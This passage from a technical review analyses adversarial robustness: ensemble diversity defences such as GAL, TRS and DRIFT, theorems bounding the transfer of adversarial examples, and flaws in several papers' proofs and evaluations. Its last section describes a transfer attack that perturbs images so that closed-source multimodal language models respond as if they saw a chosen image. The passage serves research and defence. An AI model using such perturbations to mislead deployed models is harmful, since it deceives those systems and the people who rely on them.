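Other methods use different measures of diversity. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) proposed ADP, which makes the members agree on the right label but disagree about the wrong ones. On a photograph of a cat, one member might rank "dog" second and another "truck". Their gradients can still point the same way, so a single perturbation may lower the score for "cat" on both. *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) measures the gradient diversity of the whole ensemble, uses this measure in training, and reports that it correlates with robustness.

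The TRS method adds two penalties for each pair of members F and G:

λ_a |cos θ| + λ_b max (‖∇ℓ_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G(x̂)‖),

where θ is the angle between the gradients at the training image x, the maximum runs over images x̂ close to x, and λ_a and λ_b set the weights. Training searches for the worst x̂ in six gradient steps and widens the search region as it goes on.

Yang and colleagues reject opposed gradients as contradictory, so they penalise the absolute cosine, which makes perpendicular gradients the optimum. This gives up some protection in theory, as the table shows, but it avoids gradients that cancel. If the members' gradients cancel, the average loss has no gradient at the clean image. A simple white-box attack then has no direction to start in, and the ensemble can look more robust than it is.

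The second penalty is the "smoothness" loss described earlier, which limits a local version of B rather than β. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues nevertheless describe the training as a heuristic for reducing the Lipschitz constant of the gradients. Shorter gradients make each individual member harder to fool, so any gain from TRS could come from them rather than from diversity.

### How much does the cosine penalty add?

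Yang and colleagues trained ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with full access to the members. The table shows the share of test images that each ensemble still classified correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an iterative attack, run here for 50 steps from a random start. DVERGE trains each member on misleading image features computed from the other members, which makes it a form of adversarial training.

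| Training | One-step attack, 0.02 per pixel | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine penalty and gradient length at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The ensemble trained with only the cosine penalty kept 56.1% accuracy under the one-step attack but none under PGD, even at half the radius. The penalty separates the gradients at the training images but doesn't stop them from changing quickly nearby, as they do around the zigzag boundaries described earlier, and an iterated attack can follow those changes. Yang and colleagues plotted the decision boundary of a GAL ensemble and found it very irregular.

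Penalising gradient length at the training image helped a little, and penalising it across the neighbourhood helped far more. An appendix tests the neighbourhood penalty without the cosine term. With perturbations of up to 0.02 per pixel, this ensemble kept 13.8% accuracy under PGD, compared with 15.1% for full TRS. On MNIST, at 0.15 per pixel, it kept 80.7%, compared with 85.1%. Shorter gradients therefore account for most of the robustness to PGD on both datasets. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the neighbourhood penalty contributes more than the cosine term, though they consider both important.

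The cosine penalty made a larger difference against some other attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 43.0% to 58.1% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation instead of using a fixed radius. Under a one-step attack at 0.04 per pixel, it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 24.9%. But the ensemble with only the cosine penalty reached 35.0% under the same one-step attack and failed completely against PGD, so the one-step result is weak evidence of robustness.

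The effect of the cosine penalty is also hard to separate from tuning. Yang and colleagues report results for eight combinations of penalty weights and search radii on MNIST. Accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel ranged from 57.4% to 85.1%, and the headline result uses the best combination. Making the cosine penalty five times stronger lowered accuracy from 85.1% to 69.9% in one setting and raised it from 57.4% to 80.0% in another. Both changes are much larger than the 4.4 points the penalty appears to add.

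The ablation would also need a single network trained with the neighbourhood penalty to measure how robust individual members are. The 13.8% comes from three networks, which may differ somewhat even without a cosine penalty.

A comparison with adversarial training also suggests that diversity adds little on CIFAR-10. Under PGD at 0.01, an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks still correctly classified 88.4% of the images it got right when clean. Adding the TRS penalties raised this to 90.7%. At 0.02, the increase was from 76.1% to 76.6%. The 50.5% for TRS alone is a share of all images, but the adversarially trained ensemble would do better on that measure too unless its clean accuracy were below about 57%.

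One gain on MNIST was much larger. Under transferred attacks at 0.4 per pixel, twice the radius used in adversarial training, adding TRS raised accuracy from 8.1% to 98.5%. At 0.3, where both ensembles were above 98%, the gain was only 0.5 points.

### Low transfer between members does not stop a joint attack

Diversity training can work well against attacks built on separately trained models. Kariyappa and Qureshi tested GAL only in this setting, attacking five-member ensembles with examples built on other ensembles of the same architecture. For ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10, the strongest of five attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and a GAL ensemble with 50.0% when perturbations were limited to 0.03 per pixel. At 0.09, the accuracies were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.9% to 84.0%.

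The advantage persisted when they combined GAL with ensemble adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images from a fixed, separate model. The combination raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 65.9% to 71.3% at 0.03 and from 30.5% to 46.3% at 0.09. They also found fewer perpendicular directions that fooled a GAL ensemble. However, that test builds its candidate directions from the sign of the gradient, so an uninformative gradient would also lower the count. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* found this effect in one adversarially trained network, where the search found no adversarial direction for about 80% of images but at least 90 for most of the rest.

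*TRS* reports that, on CIFAR-10 with changes limited to 0.01 per pixel, the same GAL ensemble kept 74.6% accuracy under transferred attacks and 8.3% under PGD with full access. The transferred attacks were strong enough to reduce an ordinary target to 10.0% accuracy. They came from ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight members, with 18 attempts per image. These results are consistent with GAL's original claim about transferred attacks, but its protection depended on the attacker not having access to the ensemble's members.

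TRS did better in both settings, with 82.3% and 50.5% at the same radius. Against transferred attacks at 0.04, it kept 55.0%, compared with 28.2% for DVERGE and 22.0% for GAL. But all these attacks were computed on models trained in the ordinary way. In the clipping experiment described earlier, a target lost much of its advantage when the attacker trained the source the same way. An attacker could likewise train a separate TRS ensemble as the source. Kariyappa and Qureshi left attacks computed on diversity-trained ensembles to future work.

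Transfer from one member to another is an even less reliable guide to an ensemble's robustness. PGD on the whole TRS ensemble reduced its accuracy to 15.1% at a radius of 0.02 per pixel, although Yang and colleagues report low transfer rates between its members at 0.04 and take these as evidence of robustness. The geometry makes this result expected, because an attacker who computes on all the members can use a direction between their gradients. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* had earlier reduced transfer between pairs of small networks to 17%, but that figure describes perturbations computed on one network of a pair and does not limit an attack on both.

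Measured robustness also depends on how many steps the attack runs. Yang and colleagues found that ADP and GAL were much less robust than their developers had reported, because the original tests had stopped the attacks too early, and they cite an earlier evaluation that reached the same conclusion. Extending PGD from 50 to 1,000 steps at 0.01 lowered ADP's accuracy from 9.0% to 2.9%, DVERGE's from 37.1% to 35.7%, and TRS's from 50.5% to 50.2%.

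The TRS result stayed stable when the attack ran longer, so stopping the attack too early does not explain it. Another method could still find perturbations that this attack misses, but two further checks support the figure. Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, left 48.8% accuracy on average. Transferred attacks also did less damage than the white-box attack at the same radius. If they had done more, that would have suggested that the ensemble's gradients were misleading the white-box attack.

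Even so, the ensemble's robustness is modest. A limit of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, whereas many of the transfer experiments in earlier sections used 8/255. Training is also slow. On one graphics card, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 1,292 seconds for TRS, 350 for DVERGE and 139 for GAL. The TRS ensemble's clean accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary ensemble.

### Random filters with different gradients

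*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) applies the idea to a single pretrained classifier. It places four small trainable filters in front of the classifier and passes each image through one chosen at random. Each filter adds the output of two convolutional layers to the image, so the classifier needs no retraining. The defence adds about 0.4 milliseconds per image, compared with several seconds for a diffusion-based purifier.

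They define the "gradient consensus" of two filters as the squared cosine between the loss gradients computed through them. Training penalises this quantity only indirectly, through squared cosines between derivatives of the filters' outputs, and between derivatives of the classifier's raw outputs, along random combinations of those outputs. Two more losses preserve clean accuracy and train the filters against perturbations computed on the bare classifier.

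A lemma in the paper states that a perturbation computed on filter i fools filter j with probability at most C·ε·G·Γ. Here G bounds the gradient length, C depends on smoothness and the loss margin, and Γ is the gradient consensus, which uses the squared cosine between the filters' gradients. The paper's argument for the lemma does not justify squaring the cosine, because to first order filter j's loss rises in proportion to the cosine itself. At a cosine of 0.1, the perturbation raises filter j's loss by 10% as much as one computed on filter j directly, but the lemma multiplies the bound by 0.01.

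The lemma also fails when the gradients are perpendicular. Γ is then zero, so the bound rules out transfer, but curvature alone can fool a model with a perpendicular gradient, as shown earlier. A correct bound would need a separate curvature term that remains when Γ is zero. The lemma also uses a per-pixel limit, under which the cosine does not determine the effect of a sign step.

Its main theorem applies the lemma to the average over filters and covers only perturbations computed on a single filter. An attacker who knows the defence would use all the filters. If the four filters' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, a step of Euclidean length ε along their sum has a component of ε/2 along each. Every filter's loss then rises by half as much as it would if the attacker targeted that filter alone, even though the gradient consensus is zero.

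The experiments show this gap between single-filter and joint attacks. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with a limit of 4/255 and 40 attack steps. Expectation over transformation means averaging gradients over random draws of the filter.

| How the attacker computed the perturbation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| On one filter, tested on another | 71.0% to 77.3% |
| Average of 5 random draws per step | 57.6% |
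| Average of 10 random draws per step | 44.4% |
| Average of 20 random draws per step | 38.6% |

The paper's main results use five draws per step. If each filter is equally likely, five draws include only about three of the four filters on average. An attacker with full access could compute the gradient through each filter once, which takes four passes and removes the randomness from the average. Even the accuracy measured with 20 draws may therefore be too high. Accuracy still fell by 5.8 points between 10 and 20 draws at this radius, and by 6.3 points at 8/255.

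Guesmi and Shafique also report an attack that replaces the filters' derivatives with those of the identity function. This technique helps against defences without usable derivatives, but these filters have them. On ResNet-v2, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.8% to 60.2% when the attacker made this substitution. The lower figure is the better estimate because it comes from the stronger attack, but they present the higher one as evidence of robustness.

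The losses that separate the gradients seem to matter much more here than in TRS. Without them, ResNet-v2 kept only 3.7% accuracy under the five-draw attack, compared with 53.8% with both losses. But filters with very different gradients also make an average of five draws noisier, so the ablation doesn't show whether the losses made the system more robust or the attack less accurate. Rerunning the ablation with the exact average over the four filters would separate these effects. The sample also seems small. Most of the ResNet-v2 percentages are multiples of 1/189, which suggests about 189 test images and a standard error of up to 3.6 points.

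A further check compares the computed gradient with measured changes in the loss along random directions of length 1. It gives little evidence that the gradients are informative, because the mismatch is at least as large as the typical slope being measured. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which the paper describes as small. The median gradient length was 1.67, and a 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction is typically only 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.004.

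### What would a certificate for a diverse ensemble need?

Guesmi and Shafique compare their results with randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee that no perturbation within a certain Euclidean distance changes the answer. At a radius of 2 on ImageNet, a smoothed ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 28.0%, while DRIFT had 45.7% accuracy under attack. They warn against treating these numbers as equivalent. The certified accuracy holds for every perturbation within that radius, while DRIFT's accuracy was measured only against the attacks they ran.

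Gradient diversity can enter a guarantee of this kind, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that an ensemble averages its members' scores. Let M be the gap between the average score of the true label and that of a wrong label on the clean image, and let ḡ be the gradient of this gap. If β now limits how fast that gradient can change, the wrong label cannot overtake the true one within distance ε as long as

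M > ε‖ḡ‖ + βε²/2.

The prediction is safe if this holds for every wrong label. When the N members' gaps have gradients of length l and pairwise cosine c, the average gap has a gradient ḡ of length l√((1 + (N − 1)c)/N). More diverse gradients, meaning a smaller c, therefore shorten ḡ and increase the guaranteed distance. Unlike the transfer theorems, this condition covers a white-box attack on the ensemble and applies to each image separately.

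With M = 0.6, l = 2 and β = 0.8, a single model is safe up to a distance of 0.28. Three members with perpendicular gradients and the same average gap are safe up to 0.45, an increase of 58%. The gradients at the clean image matter less when the loss curves more. With β = 8, the distances are 0.21 and 0.27, an increase of only 27%.

The confidence gap M matters as much as the angle between the gradients. With β = 0.8, the three-member ensemble loses all of its advantage if diversity training reduces M from 0.6 to about 0.36. GAL and TRS both lowered clean accuracy, so they may also have reduced the gap, although their published results do not report it. A certificate would also need a proven limit on β. Neither a cosine penalty nor a search for long gradients near the training images provides one.

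## Can transfer be bounded without worst-case gradient similarity?

The cosine-based theorems depend on the lowest or highest gradient similarity over all inputs, which an attacker cannot compute without the target's gradients. Other theorems avoid this worst case by using how the attack shifts the distribution of images, the geometry of the training data, or the shape of the source model's loss. A statistical argument can also use many source models instead of one.

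### Accuracy and the shift in the data

An appendix of *TRS* proves a lower bound on G's error under attack that depends on the total variation distance ρ between clean and perturbed images, and not on gradients, a smoothness constant or the perturbation radius. ρ is the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the probability that a clean image falls in the set and the probability that a perturbed one does. If ρ = 0.1, a test based only on the image can flag perturbed images at most 10 percentage points more often than clean ones.

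Suppose that each model misclassifies at most a share e of clean images and that the attack fails on F with probability at most α. The theorem states that the attack then fails on G with probability at most

α + 2e + ρ.

The proof starts from the fact that F and G disagree on a clean image only if at least one of them is wrong, which has probability at most 2e. They therefore disagree on a perturbed image with probability at most 2e + ρ. Whenever F is wrong and G agrees with it, G is wrong too. The theorem covers only two labels, but this argument works for any number of labels.

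With α = e = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1, G would misclassify at least 75% of perturbed images. Subtracting 2e for errors on clean images would give a transfer probability of at least 65%. An attacker could, in principle, estimate every term except G's accuracy without access to G, and G's owner may publish its accuracy. Yang and colleagues say the theorem explains why we should expect transfer between accurate classifiers.

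However, ρ cannot be this small for a genuine adversarial attack, as a short calculation shows. Consider the set of images that F misclassifies. It contains at most a share e of clean images. If the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged, the set also contains every perturbed image on which the attack succeeds, which is at least a share 1 − α. The total variation distance is therefore at least 1 − α − e, and

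α + 2e + ρ ≥ 1 + e.

The theorem's upper bound on the failure rate on G is then above 100%, so it is uninformative. In the example, ρ would have to be at least 0.9, not 0.1.

If the perturbation changes the true label on a share s of images, the same reasoning shows that the theorem can guarantee errors by G on at most s − e of them. The theorem works well for an "attack" that swaps every photograph of a cat for a random photograph of a dog, and vice versa. If the two classes are equally common, ρ is zero. With e = 0.05, the theorem correctly guarantees that G's output differs from the original label at least 85% of the time, but most of those outputs correctly describe the new photograph.

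Total variation distance is also a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. If one-pixel images only have the values 0.2 and 0.8, adding 0.01 to each makes ρ equal to 1.

The proof needs a small ρ only to ensure that F and G disagree about as rarely on perturbed images as on clean ones. Replacing ρ with the actual increase in disagreement avoids the contradiction, but measuring that increase requires running the attack on G.

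### Directions that follow from the training data

In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) prove that accurate classifiers of certain kinds must share an adversarial direction. They derive this alignment from the models and the data instead of assuming it.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1, which predicts the sign of w · x + b, where w has length 1. Its input gradient lies along w at every image. The gradient similarity of two such classifiers for the true label is therefore the cosine between their weight vectors at every image, so the worst case equals the average.

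Suppose some linear classifier separates the training set perfectly. The margin of such a classifier is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example. Let w* be the weight vector of the classifier with the largest margin, γ*. By the theorem, moving a training example far enough along −w* (for label +1) or w* (for label −1) changes the prediction of every linear classifier that classifies the whole training set correctly.

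The proof uses a standard fact about w*, which is that it equals a sum Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ over the training examples, with aᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ aᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other classifier,

w · w* = Σ aᵢyᵢ(w · xᵢ + b).

If the classifier classifies every example correctly, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the angle between w and w* is less than 90°.

This result gives a bound on gradient similarity. If the classifier has margin γ, the sum is at least γ Σ aᵢ. Because the coefficients aᵢ add up to 1/γ*, the cosine between w and w* is at least γ/γ*. Two classifiers whose margins are both at least 90% of the maximum are each within 25.8° of w*, so their gradients have a cosine of at least 0.62. To guarantee the cosine of 1/2 that the *TRS* lower bound requires, both margins must be at least 87% of the maximum.

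With smaller margins, the gradients can oppose each other even when both classifiers are perfectly accurate. Suppose the training examples are (0, 1) and (5, 1) with label +1 and (0, −1) with label −1, so that w* = (0, 1) and γ* = 1. Let F predict the sign of 10x₁ + x₂ and G the sign of −0.3x₁ + x₂ + 0.75. Both classify all three examples correctly, but the cosine between their weight vectors is −0.19. A step of any length from (5, 1) against F's weight vector makes G more confident in the correct label. A long enough step along −w* fools both classifiers, but an attacker who computes the gradient of F will not find that direction.

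The theorem also does not limit the step's length. In this example, the step along −w* must be longer than 51 to fool F at (5, 1), more than nine times the distance to the training example of the other class. Charles and colleagues prove that a step just longer than γ* fools each accurate classifier on at least one example. They then conclude that one step length works for every accurate classifier and every training example. That does not follow, and the example above contradicts it. If F predicts the sign of 100x₁ + x₂ instead, it is still accurate, but the step must be longer than 501.

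A further theorem allows training errors and separate training sets. Two linear classifiers each learn from n examples drawn independently from the same distribution. No image is longer than R and no weight vector longer than W. Each classifier gets all but a share q of its training examples right with a score of at least 1. With probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on at least

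(1 − 2q)n − 2WR√n − 4√(n ln n)

examples from each training set. For n = 10,000, q = 0.05 and WR = 10, this is about 5,800 examples, or 58%. The guarantee disappears once WR exceeds 39. The direction comes from the examples that both classifiers get right, so an attacker cannot compute it exactly without querying G. In the simpler case of a shared, separable training set, the data alone determine w*.

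The paper's result for neural networks requires strong restrictions. It applies to ReLU networks that have one hidden layer and no negative output weights, and that predict +1 when their output exceeds a threshold. The output of such a network is a convex function of the image, so the region with label −1 is convex. If v points from a −1 training example to a +1 training example, then for every such network that classifies both examples correctly, moving any image far enough along v takes it out of the −1 region.

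The printed proof assumes that the +1 example violates all the linear constraints that define the region, which is not always true. One violated constraint is enough, because moving any image far enough along v makes it violate that constraint.

This direction also works on linear classifiers, but w* need not work on these networks. The paper's counterexample for this claim contains an error, because its network outputs 0.25 for one example of each class, but a simpler network shows that the claim is correct. If the examples (−1, 1) and (1, 1) have label +1 and (0, −1) has label −1, then w* = (0, 1). A network that predicts +1 when |x₁| > 1/2 and −1 otherwise classifies all three correctly, but moving (0, −1) along w* never changes x₁, so the prediction stays −1.

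The experiments show a similar asymmetry. Charles and colleagues trained 50 small neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. Attacks on the networks fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did, but attacks on the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. The theorems do not cover these experiments, because the perturbations were limited and the networks were unrestricted. The asymmetry may also have arisen because the networks were harder to fool.

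### Flatness around the adversarial example

A flatness bound uses the source model's loss near the adversarial example x′. The idea is that if the loss stays high across a wide region around x′, the example should also work on a slightly different model. Flatness here refers to changes in the image, not changes in the model's weights as in sharpness-aware training.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, combine two measures of flatness within a distance r of x′. One, Ψ₀, is the largest drop in F's loss. The other, Ψ₁, is r times the greatest length of F's gradient. They argue that attacks using only one measure can settle on regions that look flat but have steep drops nearby. Their combined measure Ψ is a weighted average of the two. In terms of the ordinary loss for the true label, their theorem states that

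average of G's loss within r of x′ ≥ F's loss at x′ − Ψ − D,

where D is the largest difference between the two models' losses in that neighbourhood.

The theorem bounds an average loss, not the probability of transfer. An attacker can compute F's loss and estimate Ψ on the source, but D depends on G's loss near the adversarial example. Suppose F's loss at x′ is 6 and Ψ is 0.5. If D is 4, G's average loss is at least 1.5, which is promising for the attacker. But if the attack fails and G's loss at x′ is 0.1, then D is at least 5.9, so the lower bound on the average loss is at most −0.4, which is uninformative. The theorem holds in both cases because D is larger when the attack transfers poorly.

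The formula also gives no reason to prefer the combined measure. In the Euclidean norm, F's loss cannot drop by more than r times its greatest gradient length, so Ψ₀ is never larger than Ψ₁, and the bound is tightest when it uses Ψ₀ alone. At x′ itself, the bound does not depend on flatness, because G's loss there is at least F's loss minus the difference between the two.

Flatness does give a guarantee if the target is a shifted copy of the source. If G's loss at every image equals F's loss at a point at most r away, then G's loss at x′ is at least F's loss there minus Ψ₀, and the bound does not depend on D. How well this assumption describes two separately trained networks has to be tested empirically.

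To connect loss with attack success, Zhang, Wang and colleagues assume that attacks succeed more often on models where the attacked images have a higher loss. They support this assumption with two attacks from one source network, but it does not hold in general. For example, if a two-class model has losses of 0.1 and 10 on two images, its mean loss is 5.05 and it misclassifies one image. If both losses are 1, the mean is only 1, but the model misclassifies both images.

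Their attack transferred better than six others when each pixel value could change by at most 16/255. For example, perturbations computed on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 on 95.2% of 1,000 images, compared with 90.5% for the best alternative. But these results provide little evidence about the flatness term. The direct version of the objective worked much worse, so the final attack also adds the gradients at three nearby points. With the published settings, the flatness term changes the weight of each gradient by less than 0.2%, so the attack follows almost exactly the sum of the gradients at four nearby points. Raising the loss at several neighbouring points may itself lead to flatter regions, as the paper's plots suggest, but the theorem does not analyse that procedure.

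### The target as another random model

A statistical approach avoids D by assuming that the source models and the target are independent draws from one population, such as networks that differ only in random initialisation. An attack's success on many sources is then evidence of how well it will work on a target the attacker has never seen.

If an attacker picks a perturbation without looking at any model, and it fools all of five randomly drawn models, then with 95% confidence it fools at least 55% of the population, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. If the attacker tried 1,000 perturbations to find one that fools all five, the guarantee falls to 14%, because having more perturbations to choose from makes it easier to find one that fits those particular models. If the attacker still tries 1,000 perturbations but finds one that fools all of 50 randomly drawn models, the guarantee is 82%. Statistical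 bounds account for the attacker's range of choices with a complexity term.

Simply counting perturbations makes this term very large. On CIFAR-10, a limit of 8/255 lets each of an image's 3,072 pixel values change in up to 17 ways, and guaranteeing even 50% would take about 12,600 source models. A useful bound has to account for similar perturbations having similar effects.

For smooth models, the gradients provide such a bound. Let ḡ be the mean input gradient of the population at one image and ḡ_N the mean over N source models. For any perturbation δ of length at most ε, the first-order rise in the mean loss is δ · ḡ_N on the sources and δ · ḡ on the population. These differ by at most ε‖ḡ_N − ḡ‖. Since no gradient is longer than B, the expected distance between the two means is at most B/√N. Allowing for curvature, on average over draws of the sources,

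mean rise on the population ≥ mean rise on the sources − εB/√N − βε².

This guarantee holds even when the attacker uses the sources to choose δ, and it has no gradient similarity term. Similarity affects it only through the rise in loss that the attacker achieves on the sources, which the attacker can measure. If the source gradients are perpendicular, no perturbation raises the mean source loss by more than εB/√N to first order, so the guarantee is zero or less.

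The table applies the formula with ε = 0.5, B = 2 and negligible curvature. All gradients have length 2, each pair has a cosine similarity of 0.25, and the attacker steps along the mean source gradient.

| Source models | Mean rise on the sources | Guaranteed mean rise on the population | Actual mean rise on the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
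| 64 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

At a cosine of 0.25, the *TRS* lower bound guarantees nothing, whereas four source models are enough for a positive guarantee here. But a guarantee on the mean loss is much weaker than one on the share of models fooled. In the earlier two-class example, a model errs once its loss rises by 0.343. No model's loss can rise by more than εB = 1, so a mean rise of 0.39 guarantees only that about 7% of the population errs. In the table's last row, all the models would err.

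Diversity among the models can also raise the mean loss without improving transfer. Let p be the true label's score under a randomly drawn model. If the loss is (1 − p)², its mean is

(1 − p̄)² + variance of p,

where p̄ is the mean score. The first term measures how vulnerable the models are on average, and the second measures how much they differ. If every model in a two-class problem has p = 0.4, the mean loss is 0.36 and all of them are wrong. If half have p = 0 and half have p = 0.8, the mean score is the same and the mean loss rises to 0.52, but only half are wrong.

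The attacker can measure or estimate the quantities in the formula without access to the target, except for proven limits on B and β. The attacker cannot check the assumption that the target belongs to the population, which fails if the defender trains differently, as in the experiments with low learning rates.

### Comparing two single steps

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about which of two gradient steps on a source model helps more against an unseen target. The paper studies multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. The attacker alters an image so that the target model responds as if it saw a different, chosen image, using a source model to make the features of the two images more alike.

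The theorem divides each image's features into K clusters and gives each pair of clusters, one from each image, a share of the total weight. Uniform matching gives every pair the same weight. Balanced optimal transport gives more weight to similar pairs, while keeping each cluster's total weight at 1/K. An entropy term with coefficient h spreads the weight more evenly.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the clusters have a correct one-to-one pairing and that, on the source, the features of each wrong pair have a cosine similarity at least Δ lower than those of the correct pair for the same cluster. The second concerns the target, whose objective is higher when the image looks more like the chosen one. Let g be the gradient of this objective. The dot product of g with the source's gradient for a pair must be within ν of some a > 0 for correct pairs and within ν of −b ≤ 0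 for wrong ones.

Uniform matching puts a share 1 − 1/K of the weight on wrong pairs. Optimal transport puts at most (h ln K)/Δ there. The dot product of g with the combined source gradient is therefore higher for optimal transport by at least

κ = (a + b)(1 − 1/K − (h ln K)/Δ) − 2ν,

provided that this is positive and (h ln K)/Δ is below 1.

The paper's experiments use K = 10 and h = 0.1. With these values, Δ must exceed 0.256 even if ν is zero. At Δ = 0.5, optimal transport puts at most 46% of the weight on wrong pairs, compared with 90% for uniform matching. If a = 1, b = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, κ is 0.46. Requiring b to be nonnegative is stricter than necessary. The calculation needs only a + b to be positive, so wrong pairs may also help the attacker, as long as correct pairs help more.

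A final assumption is that the target's gradient has a Lipschitz constant L along both steps, which is a local version of β. Let t be the step size, λ the weight of the feature-matching term and D now the greatest length of the two update directions. After one step, the target's objective is higher with optimal transport by at least

tλκ − Lt²D².

The second term is the familiar curvature allowance, applied once to each step. The gap is positive only if t is below λκ/(LD²).

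This theorem avoids the worst case because it applies to one image and one perturbation, but it still assumes alignment with the target's gradient. The attacker can compute the costs and the update directions on the source, and can check Δ if they know the correct pairing. Computing a, b, ν and L requires the target's gradients, which are unavailable for a closed model.

Both attacks can fail even when the gap is positive. If the optimal transport step raises the objective from 0.20 to 0.23 and the other step raises it to 0.21, optimal transport is better, but the target may still describe the original image in both cases. The guarantee also covers only the first step. After that, the two attacks have reached different images, and the assumptions would have to hold again at each. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues used 300 steps, a per-pixel limit and an unbalanced form of transport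 that the theorem does not cover.
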